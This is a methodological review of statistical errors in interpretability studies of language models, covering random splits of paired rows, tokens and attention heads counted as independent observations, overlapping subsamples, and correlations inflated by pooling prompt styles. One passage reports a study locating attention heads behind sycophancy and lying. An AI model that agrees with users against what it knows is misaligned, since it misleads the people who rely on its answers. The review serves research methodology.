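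Randomly splitting rows into training and test data can inflate a probe's accuracy when the rows come in linked pairs. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects this error in an earlier version of the paper, which used probes to tell which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. One probe read the difference between the activations for the two replies. Each pair of replies supplied two rows, the difference and its exact negative, with opposite labels. The random split often put one row in the training data and the other in the test data, and the probe's design guaranteed that if it got the first right, it would get the second right too. The probe scored 84.5% with the random split and 61.5% when Kirin split the data by pair.

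The other probe classified each reply separately and scored only 21.75%. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply from the pair was in the training data, with the same preceding conversation and the opposite label. The probe had learned to associate the conversation with that label, so it gave the test reply the wrong one. The first version of the paper presented this result as evidence that the model represents preference only as a comparison between replies. Splitting by pair raised the score to 54.9% and removed that evidence. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes the same fault in another set of paired examples, where a probe's accuracy at one layer was 24% with a random split and 56% when pairs stayed together.

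Exact copies are the extreme case. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a control in which a probe should have found nothing but scored close to 1.0. Some activation vectors were bit-for-bit identical, and copies were on both sides of the split.

Sometimes the split makes almost no difference. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe for errors in reasoning scored within 0.003 AUROC of its original result on all five models when the researchers kept all variants of a problem on the same side of the split. Nobody can tell in advance whether the split will matter, so it makes sense to run both splits. Kirin also recommends checking that no group has rows on both sides of the split.

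Even with a clean split, a probe could predict wrong answers by detecting that a question is hard, including questions it has never seen. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), a probe used the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning on logic puzzles to predict whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.758. On a second set of puzzles, simple features of the question combined with the model's confidence did about as well. Kirin therefore also compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, so that difficulty was equal. The probe gave the correct answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs. That is better than chance, but 73 comparisons is far fewer than the number of tokens or even responses.

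### Counting traces instead of tokens

Some researchers count the right units from the start. In *EPIKV*, Kolawole and Smith (2026) aimed to save memory during long chains of thought by discarding tokens the model no longer needs. To find out which tokens matter, they overwrote short stretches of a reasoning trace (the full text of one chain of thought) and checked whether the model's answer changed. They then correlated each token's importance with how sharply each layer's activations changed when the model produced that token.

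Each trace contains up to thousands of tokens, which are strongly related. The effective sample size in *EPIKV* is therefore the number of traces, and the standard error of a correlation is 1/√n:

| Problems | Traces | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 352 | 0.053 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 72 | 0.118 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition math) | 11 | 0.301 |
| AIME 2024, different attention software | 8 | 0.354 |

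On this basis, the authors made claims about individual layers for MATH-500 and GSM8K but not for AIME, where they reported only the average sign of the correlation across groups of layers. Counting each token as an observation would have appeared to remove the need for this caution. On a second model, Qwen-7B, they had labels for 123,599 tokens, and the highest correlation in the middle layers was 0.122. That is 43 standard errors from zero if every token is independent, but only about one if each of the 72 traces counts as a single observation.

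Even the claims for MATH-500 are weakly supported, judging by the reported standard errors. In the middle layers where a sharp change marked an important token, the correlations were 0.04 to 0.11, all within one standard error of zero. Of the higher layers, where a sharp change marked an unimportant token, only three had correlations more than two standard errors from zero.

But a standard error of 1/√n, where n is the number of traces, is probably too large. It fits a dataset in which each trace contributes a single pair of values, whereas a long trace can provide a reasonable estimate of the correlation on its own. For the 20 responses in *Thought Anchors*, the formula would give a standard error of 0.22, while the published interval implies about 0.04. It would be better to calculate the correlation within each trace and base the standard error on how much it varies between traces. This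 would also deal with a problem that Kolawole and Smith point out, that the size of the activation changes drifts over the course of a trace. With only 8 to 11 traces, though, even that variation would be hard to estimate.

Researchers can apply the same principle by resampling whole stretches of text. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026) compared training methods by measuring prediction errors on about 10.5 million tokens. It computed confidence intervals by resampling 80 blocks of 131,072 consecutive tokens, which keeps related tokens together. The paper notes that different blocks may still come from the same book. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) compares types of token and resamples whole sequences for the same reason.

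### Sixty-four subsamples of 250 points

Researchers can also create observations by drawing repeatedly from the same data, but unlike additional tokens or cells, these contain no new information. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* followed the shape of activations in four models during fine-tuning on helpful, harmless or mixed examples. The researchers had 250 points, one per prompt, for each combination of prompt type, layer and training stage. They drew 64 random subsamples of 160 points to see how much their measures of shape depended on the choice of prompts.

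Two such subsamples share 160 × 160 / 250 ≈ 102 points on average. For a simple average, if each point has variance σ², a subsample's mean has variance σ²/160. The means of two subsamples have covariance σ²/250, so their correlation is 160/250 = 0.64. The design effect for 64 subsamples is then 1 + 63 × 0.64 ≈ 41, and the effective sample size is about 1.55 independent subsamples. Drawing more subsamples cannot raise it above 250/160 ≈ 1.56, because together they contain only 250 points.

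A t-test on the subsamples would be even less accurate, because it would estimate noise from the differences among subsamples that share most of their points. Its standard error would be about 11 times too small. If two sets of activations came from separate prompts and had the same true average, the test would find a significant difference about 85% of the time. The study's shape measures are more complicated than an average, but they are computed from the same 250 points.

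The study's comparison of training objectives is limited more by the number of training runs than by the number of prompts. The study used the same prompts for every objective, so some of the noise from the choice of prompts cancels. But each model originally had only one run per objective. Subsampling can show that two particular fine-tuned models differ, which is already clear, but it can't show whether another run on the same kind of data would differ in the same way.

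The researchers therefore wanted a permutation test that shuffles the objectives among whole runs. With only one run per objective, this test cannot detect a difference, because their statistic adds up the distances between all three objectives and swapping the labels never changes it. They then trained three runs per objective for three of the models, which gives 1,680 ways to divide nine runs among the objectives. They give the smallest possible p-value as 1/1,681. But swapping the labels of the three groups still leaves the statistic unchanged, so at least six of the 1,680 arrangements always tie, and the true minimum is about 0.004.

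The test covered only the early part of training and gave p-values between 0.92 and 0.998. The tiny p-values from subsamples were for the end of training, so the two results don't contradict each other. For the end of training, the study relies on effect sizes instead of a significance test.

### Seven weekdays and twelve months

Combining a few items in every possible way also produces many observations. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that some language models represent the days of the week, and the months of the year, as points around a circle. To test whether the models use these circles, the researchers used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They then moved the model's representation of Monday to the position of another day on the circle, replaced the rest of the activations for that word with their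 average over all the prompts, and measured how far the model's answer shifted to match the new day.

Seven starting days and seven durations make 49 prompts. Each prompt allows six replacement days, which gives 294 interventions. For months, the total is 12 × 12 × 11 = 1,584. Engels and colleagues calculated 96% error bars by dividing the standard deviation of the effects by the square root of these totals. They explain that the bars for months are narrower because there are more values.

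The arithmetic is correct. If the effects varied equally in both tasks, the larger count would make the error bars for months 2.3 times narrower than those for days. Counting prompts would make them only 1.7 times narrower, and counting starting days and months only 1.3 times. The choice of what to count matters because many of the 294 values for days share a starting day or a duration. Each starting day appears in 42 of them, and so does each duration. If the intervention works unusually well for Monday, all 42 values that start from Monday are higher.

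A more basic problem with treating the values as a sample is that the 294 interventions cover every combination of day, duration and replacement in the task. The measurements also involve no random sampling of text, so repeating the experiment would give the same average. For this model and this sentence, the average effect therefore has no sampling error.

The error bars measure how much the average would vary across repeated samples of 294 independent interventions from an unlimited population with the same spread. They depend on how much the effects vary, but because that variation is divided by √n, they don't show whether the intervention works for nearly every day or only for some. The standard deviation, or a separate average for each day, would show this directly.

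Each task used only one sentence pattern, so the error bars do not measure how much the result would change with a different wording. They also do not measure how much it would change with a different model. Extending the durations from seven days to fourteen would double the number of interventions and make the bars about 1.4 times narrower, without adding any weekdays or wordings. A comparison that does not depend on the bars gives better evidence that the finding generalises. In the early layers of both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and for both days and months, setting the position on the circle and averaging out everything else had almost the same effect as copying in all the activations from a prompt about the other day or month.

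## Attention heads counted as observations: retrieval heads in four models

Researchers can always draw more subsamples, but the number of attention heads in a model is fixed. LLaMA-2 7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads. Heads in the same layer have a lot in common, so a researcher who treats all 1,024 as independent observations when comparing types of head can mistake a difference between layers for a difference between types.

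### Why heads resemble one another

For each token, a head multiplies the layer's input by learned weights to produce three short lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much each one contributes, then adds up their values in those proportions. All the heads in a layer share this input, so none of them can use information that is missing from it.

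Many recent models also make heads share weights. In grouped-query attention, each head has its own queries but shares keys and values with several other heads. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads per layer but only four sets of keys and values. As *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) points out, scoring these heads by their value vectors would give only four distinct scores per layer. A dataset with one row per head would then contain each score seven times.

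Training creates further similarities. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) recorded the activations of every head in several models on about 30,000 tokens and used linear regression to predict one head's keys from another's. In Llama-3.1 8B, a single other head explained a median of 57% of the variance in a head's keys, and more than half of it for 75% of pairs. Elsewhere the paper gives the median as about 50%. Five other heads explained 76% on average. In an untrained version of the model, one head explained less than 5% of another's variance on average, so sharing an input is not enough to make keys predictable. In OLMo-2, which has published training checkpoints, a head's best predictors were mostly in other layers early in training and increasingly in its own layer later.

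Heads in a layer are still far from interchangeable. Their value weights stayed nearly orthogonal throughout OLMo-2's training, so the heads read almost entirely different directions of the input. *HydraHead* (2026) found that some pairs of heads within a layer of Qwen3-1.7B were much more similar than others.

We also cannot infer from predictable keys how closely the heads' scores in a particular study are related. Two heads with similar keys can attend to different tokens because their queries differ. Two very different heads can still have linked scores, because if one can take over when a researcher ablates the other, the measured effect of each depends on the other. *HydraHead* notes that such backups make single heads look less important than they are.

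### Retrieval heads and position

Retrieval heads copy information from earlier in the text to the current position. The study mentioned earlier, whose author refused to count each head separately, looked for these heads in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The author hid a five-character passphrase in a long text and asked each model to repeat it. A head counted as a retrieval head if its strongest attention landed on the passphrase often enough.

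Switching off all 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2 reduced its accuracy at finding the passphrase from 100% to zero, while switching off 87 other heads chosen at random had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off 58 retrieval heads reduced accuracy to 58%.

The statistical question was whether retrieval heads use position differently from other heads. All four models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of dimensions in each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, with some pairs rotating faster than others. In *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, Chiang and Yogatama hypothesised that rotating through a wide range of angles stops models from using some of these dimensions, and showed in a controlled experiment that the rotation causes low use of some dimensions. If this impairs retrieval, retrieval heads might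 have lower "utility" than other heads. The retrieval-head study measured utility by the size of a head's query projection.

The author compared the average utility of the two groups using Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation of single heads. Each model had three runs with different random seeds, which changed the number of heads detected:

| Model | Retrieval heads in each run | Average d | Within-layer p in each run |
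|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 42, 36, 33 | 0.47 | 0.65, 0.28, 0.36 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 47, 49, 50 | 0.07 | 0.9998, 0.9999, 0.9997 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59, 58, 63 | −0.49 | 0.0003, 0.0003, 0.0002 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 87, 81, 85 | 0.50 | 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0002 |

LLaMA-2 and OLMo-2 have almost the same effect size. In both, the average retrieval head has higher utility than about 68% of other heads, assuming a normal distribution. But the study's main p-values, which match the averages of the three runs, are 0.43 for LLaMA-2 and 0.0001 for OLMo-2.

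### Shuffling labels within each layer

The p-values come from a permutation test. The author kept every head's utility fixed and shuffled the labels "retrieval" and "other" among the heads within each layer. A layer with five retrieval heads still had five after the shuffle, but usually different ones. The author recalculated the difference in average utility after each of 10,000 shuffles. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

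For comparison, an ordinary t-test treats all 1,024 heads as independent. For groups of n₁ and n₂ heads,

t = d · √(n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂))

A t-test recalculated from the published figures for LLaMA-2 (d = 0.47, with 42 retrieval heads and 982 others) gives t = 2.98 and p ≈ 0.003, assuming equal variance in the two groups. The study reports a much smaller naive p-value, 7 × 10⁻⁶. Without the equal-variance assumption, the test would give about the study's value if the retrieval heads' standard deviation were a little under 60% of the other heads', but the study doesn't report the standard deviations. Either p-value would normally count as significant.

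The same recalculation for OLMo-2, which has 87 retrieval heads, gives t = 4.5 and p of about 9 × 10⁻⁶. The naive test therefore finds a difference in both models, and the evidence is stronger in OLMo-2 mainly because it has twice as many retrieval heads.

The within-layer test removes differences in utility that arise only because retrieval heads are concentrated in certain layers. In a hypothetical model with two layers of ten heads, every head in the first layer has a utility of 1 and every head in the second has a utility of 2. One retrieval head is in the first layer and four are in the second. The retrieval heads average 1.8 and the other heads average 1.4, although each retrieval head has the same utility as the rest of its layer. Shuffling within layers always gives the same difference of 0.4, so the p-value is 1.

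In general, if layer l has r_l retrieval heads and an average utility of u_l, the average difference across shuffles is

D₀ = N/(N − R) · (Σ r_l u_l / R − ū)

where N is the number of heads, R is the number of retrieval heads and ū is the average utility of all heads. The term in brackets compares the layers where retrieval heads are found with the model as a whole. It is zero if every layer has the same number of retrieval heads, or if all layers have the same average utility.

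For LLaMA-2, roughly a third to two thirds of the shuffles, depending on the run, produced a difference at least as large as the real one. The shuffled differences must have been centred near the real one, at a d of about 0.4 to 0.5, so nearly all of the apparent difference between retrieval heads and other heads comes from the layers they are in. In OLMo-2, almost no shuffle produced a difference as large as the real one, so retrieval heads have higher utility than other heads in the same layers. A p-value of 0.0001 is about the smallest that 10,000 shuffles can give.

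Despite the LLaMA-2 result, retrieval heads may still differ from their neighbours. With about 40 retrieval heads, the standard error of d is about 0.16, so a within-layer difference of 0.3 in either direction would be hard to rule out.

### The p-value of 0.9998

The p-value of 0.9998 for LLaMA-3.1 is suspiciously high, although the results look like a clear absence of any effect and the author interprets them that way. With 47 retrieval heads, a d of 0.07 is about half a standard error from zero. If the shuffled differences were centred on zero, p would be around 0.64. Instead, only about 2 of the 10,000 shuffles gave a smaller difference than the real one, and the other two runs were just as extreme.

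This would happen if the shuffled differences were centred well away from zero. Retrieval heads in LLaMA-3.1 may be in layers where utility is generally high but have lower utility than the other heads in those layers. These two differences would nearly cancel in the raw comparison, so d would be close to zero. Shuffling removes the difference within layers but keeps the one between layers, so almost every shuffle would give a larger difference than the real data.

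The study's figures support this explanation. After controlling for layer, the correlation between retrieval and utility in LLaMA-3.1 is −0.15, close to Qwen's −0.21 and opposite in sign to OLMo-2's 0.18. If the explanation is right, the observed difference lies in the extreme lower tail of the shuffled differences. A test that measured its distance from the centre of that distribution would give a p-value of about 0.0004, so LLaMA-3.1 would have a significant negative effect like Qwen's. The partial correlation is not conclusive, because it uses a continuous retrieval score and may not fully remove differences between layers. The distribution of the shuffled differences would show whether the explanation is right.

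If the labels are arbitrary within layers, the permutation test gives valid p-values even when the shuffled differences are not centred on zero. But it can miss an effect that brings the raw difference closer to zero. Subtracting the layer's average utility from each head's utility before running the test would fix this, because it makes D₀ zero.

A negative effect in LLaMA-3.1 would undermine the study's description of the LLaMA models as showing no effect, but it would strengthen the study's conclusion that the rotary base alone does not determine the relationship. LLaMA-3.1 and OLMo-2 have the same rotary base, which controls how slowly the slowest dimensions rotate, yet their effects would be in opposite directions. Four models are still too few to identify what does determine the relationship.

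Even OLMo-2's well-supported difference in utility does not explain how retrieval works. Zeroing the 16 highest-utility dimensions in each of the 30 strongest retrieval heads left accuracy at 100%. Zeroing the 16 slowest-rotating dimensions instead reduced accuracy to 88.5%, and zeroing the slowest 32 reduced it to 17.5%. Zeroing 32 random dimensions left accuracy at 98%.

### Heads that share keys

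The within-layer shuffle assumes that, if retrieval heads are no different from other heads, any head in a layer was equally likely to get the label. A shift that affects all heads in the layer does not violate this assumption, but similarities within smaller groups of heads can. If heads that share keys tend to have similar utility and also tend to be retrieval heads together, shuffling breaks up these groups, which makes chance differences look smaller than they are and the p-value too low.

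Shared keys cannot explain the contrast between LLaMA-2 and OLMo-2, because every head in those models has its own keys. Sharing could affect Qwen, where seven heads use each set. The author checked whether retrieval heads cluster in these groups and concluded that they don't. Qwen's 58 retrieval heads were spread over 27 groups, an average of 2.15 per group, and only one group consisted entirely of retrieval heads.

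That average of 2.15 is much higher than chance would produce. Scattering 58 retrieval heads at random over all 784 heads in Qwen would put them in about 47 of its 112 groups, with an average of 1.24 in each of those groups. The real heads might be more clustered because they are concentrated in a few layers, which the shuffle already takes into account. But layers alone would explain the average only if the concentration were strong, for example about eight retrieval heads in each of seven layers.

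Qwen's result would probably still hold. In the worst case, retrieval heads in the same group would have identical utility, and the design effect would be about 2.15. The p-value would rise from 0.0003 to about 0.01, or somewhat higher because the groups contain different numbers of retrieval heads. A direct test could shuffle the four groups within each layer, keeping each group's labels together. That gives 24 arrangements per layer, which is enough across 28 layers.

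### When the result survives, and when the layer is the unit

Some effects remain after controlling for layers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared the heads that matter most for sycophancy with those that matter most for lying. In Gemma-2-2B, the two top-15 lists shared 13 heads, while random selection from the model's 208 heads would give an overlap of about one. Some of this overlap could arise because both kinds of head are common in the same layers, so the study shuffled labels within layers, as in the test for retrieval heads. The overlap remained significant in all eight models tested this way, at p < 10⁻⁴, the limit for 10,000 shuffles.

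The study also reports how many times larger each overlap is than random selection would produce. This ratio is 12 for Gemma-2-2B and 56 for Llama-3.1-70B. It is higher for Llama because the model has 5,120 heads, so two short lists are much less likely to match by chance. The ratio makes Llama's result look much stronger, although the overlap is a smaller share of the top heads in Llama (79%) than in Gemma (87%). The ratio also doesn't remove the contribution of layers, because its baseline is random selection from the whole model.

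Shuffling within layers cannot test a claim about a layer as a whole. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) studied how Qwen3.6-27B uses information that a prompt implies but never names, such as the language of a passage. In one analysis, Mazaheri tested whether heads in layer 39 attend more to the passage when the task requires this information, and whether the increase is larger than in three other layers. Each layer had 24 heads, and 94 of the 96 changed significantly even after a correction for multiple tests.

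Heads in all four layers changed, so those 94 results do not show that layer 39 is special. Mazaheri argues that the unit for a claim about a layer is the layer, and there were only four. If the layers were interchangeable, layer 39 would have the largest change a quarter of the time. The size of layer 39's lead also depended heavily on how the heads were summarized. The change in its strongest head was 4.5 times the median change in the other layers, but only 1.16 times the change in their strongest head. Comparing medians gave a ratio of 1.90. The first ratio compares a maximum with a median, and even a random layer scored 3.46 on it when Mazaheri shuffled the labels of all 96 heads. Mazaheri therefore reported the comparison of medians, without a p-value.

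### Pairs of heads

Studying pairs of heads multiplies the number of observations. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 heads, which form 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 pairs. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares two ways of estimating from the weights how much of one head's output a later head can read. The older measure, the Composition Score, gives more influence to directions with large weights, while the paper's new measure, the Projection Kernel, treats all of a head's directions equally.

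They correlated the two measures across the 9,504 pairs whose heads are in different layers. The rank correlation was 0.885 with the later head's query weights, 0.844 with its key weights and 0.866 with its value weights. The measures would agree to some extent by construction, because the Projection Kernel is a Composition Score, squared and rescaled, computed on matrices from which the sizes of the weights have been removed.

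Two pairs that share a head are related. If a head has unusual output weights, all of its scores with later heads may be unusually high. Among the 10,296 pairs, each one shares a head with 2 × 142 = 284 others. If scores for two such pairs have a correlation of ρ, and scores for pairs with no head in common are unrelated, the design effect for the average score is

1 + 284ρ

At ρ = 0.1 this is 29.4, so the 10,296 pairs carry about as much information as 350 independent pairs. If a pair's score were the sum of a contribution from each of its two heads, ρ would be 0.5 and the effective sample size would be 72, half the number of heads. The problem is clearer in small categories. GPT-2's 15 pairs of induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text, come from only six heads.

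For a correlation, the product of the two measures' ρ values again replaces ρ. If both were 0.3, the 9,504 cross-layer pairs would carry about as much information as 390 independent pairs. A correlation of 0.885 would still be very strong evidence of agreement, so clustering doesn't threaten this result. A permutation test should shuffle heads, moving all of a head's pairs together, because shuffling individual pairs would treat them as independent.

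More surprisingly, when Yamagiwa and colleagues kept only pairs in the top 3% on at least one measure, the correlations fell to −0.251, −0.110 and 0.186. They concluded that the measures behave differently for the highest-scoring pairs.

Selecting pairs this way lowers the correlation even if the two measures are related in the same way at high scores as elsewhere, because a pair with a modest score on one measure can enter the group only if it has a very high score on the other. If both measures were normally distributed, the correlation in the selected group would be about −0.7 for unrelated measures and about 0.3 for measures with an overall rank correlation of 0.885.

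Selection could therefore account for more than half of the fall from 0.885 to −0.251, and for most of the fall from 0.866 to 0.186. The rest may reflect real disagreement, but GPT-2's scores may not follow a normal distribution, so 0.3 is only a rough guide. Counting how many pairs appear in both top lists would be a clearer check. If the two measures were normally distributed and this strongly correlated, about 42% of the selected pairs would be in the top 3% on both.

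Yamagiwa and colleagues also compared the measures using information that came from neither. Earlier research had identified heads involved in a task where GPT-2 must complete a sentence with the correct name. They added some more, for a total of 36. They then ranked pairs of heads by each measure and scored how well each ranking picked out these 36 heads, with 1 as a perfect score. The Projection Kernel averaged 0.395 and the Composition Score 0.265. This comparison avoids the selection problem, but it rests on 36 heads and one task rather than thousands of pairs.

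### Re-drawing the donor prompts

Heads can also appear important because of which prompts a researcher happens to combine. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on a target prompt with some activations replaced by those from another prompt, the donor. If the output shifts towards what the model would produce on the donor prompt, the donor's activations carried relevant information.

Mazaheri used this method on a task of tracking objects as they swap places, testing 42 components, including whole layers and individual heads, on 140 target prompts, each with a randomly assigned donor. Mazaheri ran the experiment four times with the same settings but new random pairings. After correction for multiple tests, 21, 19, 15 and 23 components were significant in the four runs. Only 14 were significant in all four.

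Ten of the 12 components that were significant in only some runs were individual heads in layer 39. Their effects were very small, between 0.001 and 0.005 in size on a scale from 0 to 1. The results for whole layers were stable. Mazaheri concludes that one pairing can yield up to 64% more significant components than are stable (23 compared with 14), and that claims about single heads need particular caution.

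The nine extra components in the largest run could still have real effects. A real effect near the significance threshold will pass in some runs and fail in others. A component with a 70% chance of reaching significance in each run has only a 24% chance of reaching it in all of four independent runs. Head 17 in layer 39 was significant in two of the four pairings, but its estimated effect was positive in all of them (0.0028, 0.0020, 0.0012 and 0.0036), which looks more like a weak effect than no effect. Head 15, which was significant in all four, had larger effects, from 0.0058 to 0.0094.

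Averaging each target's results over its four donors and running a single test would make better use of the data than counting how often a component passes. It would also avoid treating the 4 × 140 = 560 results as independent.

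## A correlation created by pooling prompts: heads said to carry social bias

Mixing formal and casual prompts can make two unrelated measurements look correlated. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, an audit of a method for finding the attention heads behind social bias, reports a similar case. The heads' scores had a correlation of −0.758 with response length (p = 2.3 × 10⁻⁴²), but most of that correlation came from differences between four styles of prompt.

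### How the method finds bias heads

Han, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed the method in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*. They asked language models questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. In one style of prompt, they told the model to answer directly, without reasoning, and in another, to think step by step. Direct answers were unfair much more often. Han and colleagues suggested that a small group of heads produces the biased answers and stays mostly inactive during step-by-step reasoning.

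To find these heads, the method labels each response as fair or unfair and gives every head a score for that response. The score measures how strongly the head's output points in the same direction as the activations at the start of the response. If o is the head's output at one token and v is the reference direction, then

score = average over response tokens of [max(0, o · v)]²

Heads that rank near the top for unfair responses, but not for fair ones, count as bias heads.

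The audit repeated this procedure with Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 60 questions in both styles and a role-play persona that pushed the models to choose a group. A response counted as unfair if it chose one of the two groups and as fair if it declined or hedged. Among the responses that fitted either label, Qwen chose a group in 80% of direct answers and 22.5% of step-by-step ones, so the difference in behaviour replicated. Ten of the top 20 heads for unfair responses were not among the top 20 for fair ones.

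### The case for response length

Declining to choose a group usually takes more words than naming one, and Qwen's fair responses averaged 104.8 tokens, compared with 34.5 for its unfair ones. A head whose score falls as responses get longer could therefore be mistaken for a bias head. This suspicion was reasonable because length has confounded earlier results. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) found that controlling for length lowered the AUROC of some attention-based detectors of hallucination (false statements by a model) by up to 0.28.

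The author tested the idea by comparing two maps of Qwen's 784 heads. The first gave each head's average score on unfair responses minus its average on fair ones. The second compared long responses with short ones, regardless of label. The maps had a correlation of −0.950, and nine of the ten heads that scored highest for unfairness were among the ten whose scores fell most with length. On Llama the correlation was −0.768.

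The correlation is calculated across hundreds of heads, but both maps came from the same 100 responses. If every unfair response had been short and every fair one long, the two maps would have been exact mirror images, whatever the heads were doing. The correlation therefore partly measures how closely the split between fair and unfair responses matches the split between long and short ones. Using a model with more heads would not make it better evidence about length.

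The author then scored only the first 12 tokens of each response, analysed direct answers separately and weakened the persona. The results were all consistent with the length hypothesis. The paper says the correlation grew stronger with a weaker persona, which is true for direct answers alone (from −0.725 to −0.970) but not for the two styles together (from −0.950 to −0.828). None of these checks could show which property the heads tracked, because label and length almost coincided in all of the responses.

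### Sixty questions in four styles

The original data contained few short refusals and few long answers that committed to a group, so the author added two prompt styles to get more of both. The verbose style asked the model to state its choice and then explain it in detail, and the terse style asked for one short sentence. Neither mentioned fairness, stereotypes or groups. Qwen answered the same 60 questions in all four styles with the same persona, and the author kept the ten heads fixed. The labelling rule classified 151 of the 240 responses as unfair and 69 as fair, and could not classify the other 20.

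| Prompt style | Responses | Correlation of score with length | 95% interval | Correlation of score with "unfair" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60 | −0.679 | −0.80 to −0.51 | +0.780 |
| Step by step | 40 | +0.224 | −0.09 to 0.50 | +0.615 |
| Verbose | 60 | −0.277 | −0.50 to −0.02 | +0.387 |
| Terse | 60 | −0.025 | −0.28 to 0.23 | +0.725 |

The intervals come from the usual formula, not from the audit. The formula treats the responses within a style as independent, which is reasonable here because each one answers a different question.

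Only the direct answers have a correlation close to the pooled −0.758, and the correlation almost disappears in the terse style. The correlation with the label is positive in all four styles.

### Splitting a pooled correlation in two

How can the pooled correlation be stronger than the correlation in every style? Each measurement equals the average for its regime plus a deviation from that average. The deviations within a regime average zero, so the covariance of two measurements splits into two parts, with no cross terms:

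Cov(x, y) = covariance of the regime averages + average covariance within regimes

The variance of each measurement splits in the same way. Let η² be the share of a measurement's variance that lies between regimes. If x has standard deviation σ_x, its regime averages have standard deviation η_x·σ_x and its deviations have standard deviation √(1 − η_x²)·σ_x. The same holds for y. Writing each covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations, and then dividing by σ_x·σ_y, gives

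pooled r = η_x·η_y·r_between + √((1 − η_x²)(1 − η_y²))·r_within

r_between is the correlation among the regimes' averages, with more weight on larger regimes. r_within is the correlation that remains after subtracting each regime's averages from its observations. Regimes with more variation have more influence on r_within, so it can differ from a simple average of the correlations in the table.

Sociologists have known this relationship since at least 1950, when Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* gave an equivalent formula and illustrated it with the 1930 US census. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals and 0.946 across the averages of nine regions. For foreign birth and illiteracy, it was 0.118 across individuals and −0.619 across regions.

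Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, proves the formula for any grouping of the data and points out that with only two groups, r_between is exactly 1 or −1 whenever both variables' averages differ between the groups, because two points always lie on a line. Han and colleagues used two prompt styles, so any two measurements that differ on average between direct and step-by-step responses have a perfect between-style correlation, even if they are unrelated.

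With three or more groups, r_between can take any value from −1 to 1. Huang shows that a researcher who draws the groups after seeing the data can obtain almost any correlation between the group averages. In one simulation with an overall correlation of 0.35, different ways of combining the same 400 areas into 20 zones gave correlations from −0.95 to 1.00. Prompt styles are safer regimes than groups chosen afterwards, because the researcher sets them before seeing any scores.

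### Four regimes and 4,000 observations

Suppose a study has four regimes with 1,000 observations in each. For both measurements, 60% of the variance lies between regimes. The regime averages have a correlation of 0.9, and within each regime the two measurements are unrelated. The pooled correlation is then

√0.6 × √0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.54

A standard test on all 4,000 observations gives a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰. A test on the four averages gives p = 0.10. (With exactly four points, the two-sided p-value for a correlation is 1 − |r|.)

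The tiny p-value supports only the claim that the two measurements are correlated in an equal mixture of these four prompt styles, and few researchers care about that mixture. A claim that the measurements rise and fall together across prompt styles in general would rest on only four independent units, one per style. Within a single style, the correct estimate of the correlation is zero.

Correcting for the design effect changes the p-value but not the estimated correlation. The rough formula for a correlation, 1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ρ₂, gives 1 + 999 × 0.36 ≈ 361 if we use η² for the intraclass correlations. The effective sample size is then about 11 and the p-value about 0.09, close to the result from the four averages. The estimate is still 0.54, even though the correlation within every regime is zero. Pooling can also hide a real correlation if r_between and r_within have opposite signs.

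### How much of the audit's correlation came from the styles

Prompt style alone explained 63.5% of the variance in the audit's score (η² = 0.635), length alone explained 43.3%, and the label explained 27.3%. The figure for length corresponds to a linear correlation of −0.66. The reported −0.758 is probably a rank correlation, since its square is 0.575, not 0.433.

The audit does not give η² for length, but it must be high, because average lengths were about 10 tokens for terse responses, 165 for verbose ones and 384 for step-by-step. If η² is 0.9, the within-style part of the correlation can be no larger than √(0.1 × 0.365) ≈ 0.19, even if length and score were perfectly correlated within the styles. At least 0.47 of the 0.66 correlation would then come from differences between styles.

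If r_within were −0.2, r_between would have to be about −0.82. A correlation of that size across four points has a p-value of about 0.18, whereas treating all 220 responses as independent gives 2.3 × 10⁻⁴².

Style, length and label explain overlapping shares of the variance, because the style largely determines the length and also affects how often the model commits to a group. Length and label together explained 51.9%, and adding style raised this to 78.3%, so a linear effect of length and a constant effect of the label cannot account for all the differences between styles. The 63.5% explained by style may still include an effect of length, because it covers every difference between the four averages, whatever the cause.

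The author also argues that the effects of the styles do not follow length. The effects were +0.538 for terse responses, −0.641 for verbose ones and +0.479 for step-by-step ones, which were the longest. But the author calls these partial effects, and if that means they were adjusted for length, there is no reason to expect them to follow length. Comparing the average score in each style would be a more direct check.

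The same 60 questions recur in all four styles, so the 220 responses are not independent. *Repeated Measures Correlation* describes this problem in studies with several data points per participant. But the repetition matters much less than the mixing of styles. Even if all the responses to a question counted as one, leaving 60 independent responses, a correlation of −0.758 would have a p-value of about 10⁻¹².

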